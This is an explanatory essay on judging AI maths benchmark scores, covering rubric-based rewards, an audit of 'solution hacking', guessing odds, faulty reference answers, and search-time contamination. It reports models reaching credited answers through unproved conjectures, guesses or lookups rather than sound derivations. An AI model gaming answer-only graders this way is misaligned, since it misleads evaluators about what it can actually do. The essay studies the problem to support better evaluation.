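For the training experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a separate marking scheme for each problem, and a small scoring model used it to give each solution between 0 and 10 points. Mang and colleagues trained one version of the Qwen model with these scores as its reward and another with a reward only for correct answers, keeping the other settings the same.

They compared the two on AIME problems with 1,024 attempts each. Gemini checked the reasoning, and a problem counted as verified if at least one attempt had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. The standard scores below are calculated from the verified scores and the published gaps:

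| Training reward | Standard pass@1024 | Verified pass@1024 | Credited problems with no verified solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 57.9% | 26.7% | 54% |
| Rubric score | 83.9% | 62.6% | 25% |

The standard score is almost meaningless with this many attempts. A program that guessed a random number from 0 to 999 each time would get the right answer at least once on about 64% of AIME problems, more than the model trained on answers did. The verified score is much more informative, and it more than doubled with the rubric reward.

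Across the tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and unchecked operations, such as dividing by an x that might be zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to more detailed solutions, which contain more steps that can go wrong. If so, the new reward reduced the more serious false positives and increased the least serious kind, which a study with a looser criterion would not count.

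Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing Ren and colleagues' conjecture that rewarding only correct answers teaches models to take shortcuts. It shows that a different reward can reduce false positives, but not that the answer-only reward created them, which would require a comparison with the same model before training.

Some of the improvement may also come from the use of Gemini, a much stronger model. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the scoring model and judged the final results. A manual check found no sign that it favoured solutions from the model trained on rubrics. But the rubrics contain information about how to solve each problem, and the other model never received that information. Having Gemini score solutions without a rubric would help separate the effect of using rubrics from the effect of using Gemini, but Mang and colleagues considered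 this too expensive because it would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem instead of one.

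## How to read an accuracy score on a hard exam

Leaderboards usually rank models by final-answer accuracy. In the audit by Ren and colleagues, GPT-5.5 comes first on that measure but only third on derivation-adjusted accuracy, which excludes correct answers that the judges flagged as solution hacking. The last two columns of this table are not in the paper. They recalculate the adjusted scores to test how firm the new order is:

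| Model | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Adjusted, corrected for judge error | Adjusted, missing responses counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 33.9% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 34.8% | 31.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 37.5% | 32.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 33.4% | 40.4% |

The new order could be due to chance even if the judges were perfect. Each model has only about 320 solutions, so Kimi-K3's adjusted lead over GPT-5.5 is about 12 problems, or 4 points, and the sampling error on that lead could be as large as 7.5 points either way. The error is probably smaller because both models attempted the same problems, but Ren and colleagues do not report how often both models solved the same ones.

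Correcting for judge error shrinks Kimi-K3's lead to about one point and puts GPT-5.5 ahead of Gemini. The correction assumes that the earlier judge's error rates, measured against the expert labels, apply to every model's correct answers. But the experts labelled only solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini, so the judges' error rates on solutions by GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 are unknown.

Missing responses from Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matter as much. The audit's total of 3,528 solutions suggests that Ren and colleagues left them out of the scores. Counting them as wrong would put Gemini first and lower DeepSeek-V4-Pro's adjusted accuracy by 8 points.

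Gemini's position also depends on the voting rule, because its solutions were flagged only when both of the other judges agreed. On a shared sample of 300 solutions, a majority of the three judges flagged 29.5%, while all three flagged 22.0%. If a majority vote increased the number of Gemini's correct answers that were flagged by the same proportion, its adjusted accuracy would be about 39%, still slightly above GPT-5.5's.

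The difference in flagged answers between GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3 is more certain than their ranking by accuracy. The judges flagged 21% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 11% of Kimi-K3's, a gap that chance would rarely produce. GPT-5.5's narrow lead in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it derives more answers than Kimi-K3, though the audit doesn't show that Kimi-K3 derives more. Both are far ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 (11.0% accuracy) and GPT-4.1 (5.7%), and no plausible error by the judges would change that.

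### Should a shortcut count?

Ren and colleagues exclude shortcuts because people treat a score as evidence of the ability that the problems test. Guessing often works on an exam because the question has a known answer, usually a short one, and a grader confirms a correct guess. These conditions do not carry over to research, where nobody can confirm a guess without an argument and a pattern that survives every check may still be false. For example, the logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x, is larger than the actual number for every x from 2 upwards that anyone has checked. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order nevertheless reverses infinitely often.

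*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025), a post by a former IMO silver medallist, describes a gap between answers and proofs. OpenAI had reported that o3-mini-high solved 32% of FrontierMath problems using Python. The medallist tried the same model on problems from KöMaL, a Hungarian competition for school pupils, and judged it about as good as the best 8th-grader in the country. The post suggests that problems with numerical answers tend to need less creativity than proofs. The test was informal, and FrontierMath's lead mathematician replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for much longer than ordinary users can.

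The argument for counting correct answers reached by shortcuts is that finding a true statement worth proving can be the hardest part of a mathematician's work. In 1995, for example, Simon Plouffe used a numerical search to find a formula that gives base-16 digits of π without computing the earlier ones, and he and two colleagues then proved it. By this argument, a model that often finds such statements has a real mathematical skill, even if it never supplies the proof.

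In the audit, GPT-5.5 was right in about 46% of the solutions that the judges flagged and 49% of those they passed, so the flagged solutions were not blind guesses. Excluding the flagged answers also requires someone to decide which skill a problem was meant to test. In the problem about six consecutive primes, excluding them means rejecting a solution that proves its answer.

#### Three uses of a score

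The distinction matters most for forecasting research ability, because a research result needs an argument. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses no reference answers. Its 68 problems are associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and were still open in August 2026, and a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 (3%), and four other models solved none.

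OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems with known answers. The gap between that score and its 3% on open problems does not measure shortcuts, since human mathematicians have also failed to solve open problems. But the 98% was a very poor predictor of the 3%.

In the audit, the fraction of a model's correct answers that relied on shortcuts ranges from 8% to 44%. Shortcuts would do little harm to comparisons if this fraction were the same for every model. A large lead in accuracy may hold up despite these differences, but a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that a model is better at deriving answers.

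Someone who only needs the right answer, such as an engineer finishing a calculation, has less reason to care how the model found it. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* concedes this for engineering. The engineer still needs to know how consistently the model is right on that kind of problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency with 544 simple prompts. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeated runs and closely related prompts. Most failures were in visual perception, so they are not evidence about shortcuts, but they show how much a single-attempt score can overstate reliability.

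Even the engineer benefits from a derivation, because they can check it when no reference answer exists. If a model offers only guesses and half of them are right, the engineer can't tell which half by looking at them.

### Making answers harder to guess

FrontierMath's rule of thumb for problem writers is that nobody should have more than about a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing most of the mathematical work. This makes blind guesses unlikely to succeed, but a model can still do most of the work, conjecture the last step and get full credit. Models can also run Python during the test to check a conjecture on many cases before they answer.

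The 1% is also the problem writer's estimate, which may be wrong. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, one contributor to the benchmark says they treated the rule as a critical constraint, but thinks the problems vary greatly in how easy their answers are to guess. Another contributor, Daniel Litt, reportedly had not fully taken in the rule.

HLE is more vulnerable to guessing. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, 24% of the questions in an early version were multiple-choice. With five options each, blind guessing on those alone would earn about 5% of the exam's total marks. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the best model at launch scored only 8.3%.

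HLE also excluded any question that the leading models of the time could answer. This filter removed questions those models could solve properly as well as ones they could answer through shortcuts. But it doesn't stop a newer model from answering the remaining questions through better recall or better guesses.

#### Formulas as answers

A formula is much harder to get right by chance than a small whole number. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes its methods in *Intelligence Benchmarking* (2026). One of its science tests, CritPt v2, accepts symbolic expressions and Python functions as well as numbers. A function is especially hard to guess because a grader can run it on many inputs, so one lucky value earns no credit.

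Asking for a formula as the answer works better against enumeration than against recall. About two-thirds of the physics hacks in the audit involved guessing a formula, so this format does not prevent the most common shortcut in physics. The grader also has to recognise equivalent expressions, which PHYBench's original grader sometimes failed to do.

#### Audits by subject

Ren and colleagues advise auditing mixed exams such as HLE one subject at a time, because their audit suits only questions that test a derivation. This approach would leave out questions like the one asking for Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology.

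Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 open-answer HLE questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. An audit could be limited to the reasoning half, but the judges' weaknesses, especially in chemistry, would still affect it.

#### Credit for not answering

On FrontierMath, a wrong answer and a missing answer both score zero, so a model that is stuck loses nothing by guessing. A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs λ points and a guess is right with probability p, the guess is worth:

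p − λ(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and a blank scores zero. A guess with probability p of being right then gains points on average only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of a quarter of a point, a model should guess only if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. This deters a guess with a 1% chance of being right, but not an answer that relies on an unproved conjecture that is 90% likely to be true.

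A simpler option is to publish the abstention rate next to accuracy. Artificial Analysis does something similar in AA-Omniscience, a 3,000-question test that counts accuracy and hallucination rate as separate parts of the score. Neither remedy works unless the model can detect when it can't solve a problem. Under the strictest prompt in the audit's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 abstained on many problems it could have solved.

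### Wrong reference answers

A score can also be misleading because the exam itself contains mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the details:

| Problems | Original number | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 |

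Some of these may not have been wrong reference answers. An earlier changelog, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, describes other kinds of mistake. In January 2026, Epoch found that its grader had mishandled one Tier 4 problem, which five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved. A second problem had a faulty statement, and only two of the models that Epoch re-ran solved the corrected version. The test had 48 problems, so each was worth about 2 percentage points. A public problem also had a mistake in its wording. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but its author had intended a different answer.

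Defective reference answers mostly penalise valid reasoning. Of the 99 HLE physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had defective reference answers, so a model that always reasoned validly would score only about 84% on the full set of 99. A score of 95% on the uncorrected set would be suspicious, because a model could match a wrong reference answer only by making the same mistake, by luck or by having seen the answer.

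Defective problems can also limit scores in a way that is mistaken for a limit on the models' ability. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that even many repeated runs of the models then available would solve less than 70% of FrontierMath. That estimate predates the corrections, so faulty problems may account for part of the rest.

Correcting an exam can introduce bias. Ansari and colleagues reviewed only the questions that a model repeatedly got wrong. This is an efficient way to find bad questions, but it misses wrong reference answers that the model happened to match. Reviewing a random sample of all the questions, including those that models get right, would be fairer.

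### Answers found on the web

A model with a search tool may find the answer to an exam question while taking the exam. Researchers call this search-time contamination. Unlike memorisation, it does not require the answer to have been in the training data.

HLE is exposed to this because its makers published the questions and answers. Before finalising the exam, they tried to remove questions that were easy to look up. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) explains that they flagged a question as potentially searchable if a model got it right with search and wrong without it. People then checked the flagged questions and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

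The procedure used search models from early 2025, and a better search agent might find answers they missed. It also cannot help once copies of the exam are online. The makers therefore keep a private set of questions and use it from time to time to check whether models have become too well adapted to the public ones. A much higher score on the public questions than on comparable private ones would be a warning sign.

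A model can look things up without cheating, just as mathematicians read papers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* (2025) allowed web search in one comparison of models because the problems are private and consulting the literature is acceptable. But OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but separate scores for the two groups would be more informative than a single total.

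In *FrontierMath Erdős*, models have no internet access and can consult only an offline collection of papers (Burnham, 2026, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). They can do ordinary research but can't search for solutions posted later.

When a model scores higher with search than without it, the gain can include both useful background reading and answers copied from a web page. Someone has to examine the search logs to determine how much of the gain is legitimate. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, describe a similar difficulty with training data. A model's solutions can range from reproductions of published ones to combinations of known techniques that would count as research if a person produced them, and many fall somewhere in between.

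### Scores in late 2026

According to Live Science, the best HLE score rose from 8.3% in January 2025 to 48.4% in February 2026, achieved by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Human experts score about 90% in their own fields. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces a Scale AI table from 1 May 2026 in which Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 46.4%. The test conditions may have differed, so the lower figure does not imply a decline.

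Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a calibration error of 51%. This is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, so the model's confidence is a poor guide to which answers to trust. A model that scores 46% could still get stuck and guess on more than half of the questions, so shortcuts could make up a substantial part of the score. Artificial Analysis now lists the full HLE among its legacy tests.

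Scores on Tier 4 have changed much more. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved a record 15 of the 48 private problems, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a score of 98% on the corrected version, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 problems that remain private. The two scores come from different sets of problems, but corrections alone could not explain such a large increase.

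*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen*, from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), reports that Astra then solved the last unsolved problem and that Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. Every Tier 4 problem now has at least one correct answer from an AI model. This is weaker than a perfect score in a single run because it combines correct answers from separate attempts.

#### What 98% rules out

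A model that often guesses when it is stuck should also get many answers wrong. Suppose Astra had been stuck on 11 of the 41 problems and had a 50% chance of guessing each answer correctly. The probability of getting at least 10 of the 11 right would be 0.6%. With the 1% chance per problem that FrontierMath's designers had in mind, that probability would be almost zero. Unreliable guesses therefore cannot account for much of Astra's score.

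A shortcut that almost always works would produce few wrong answers. A model might recall the result, or form a conjecture and test it in Python until there was little doubt about it. It could score 98% this way without proving anything. We can therefore infer from a near-perfect score that the model rarely guessed wrong, but not how often it gave a valid argument.

Someone has to read the solutions to find out whether the reasoning behind the correct answers is valid. Several mathematicians gave GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions mostly positive reviews, though some found the explanations imprecise. Astra's solutions might be better or worse.

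Separate evidence suggests that Astra can write proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that an internal version produced results on ten open problems and formalised each argument in Lean. He cautions that having Lean proofs does not guarantee that all ten prove what OpenAI says. An OpenAI researcher acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. These results make it more plausible that Astra solved many Tier 4 problems validly, but they do not show that those 40 solutions are valid.

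### A checklist

- Find out which version of the exam the model took, how many questions it had, and whether anyone has checked the reference answers. On a 41-question test, one answer is worth 2.4 points.
- Compare the test conditions, including tools, number of attempts and time. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini-high on FrontierMath when Epoch AI's own setup produced 11%. Astra scored 99.9% or 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, depending on the software around the model, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports.
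- Estimate what a guess would earn from the form of the answers, and look at how the score treats abstentions and missing responses.
- Ask whether the model or its developer could have seen the answers, in training or through search.
- Look for a reading of the correct solutions. If there is one, check what counted as a flaw, who or what did the reading, and how often the readers were wrong.
- Ignore a lead that is smaller than the sampling error, or that depends on a judge nobody has tested on the models in question.
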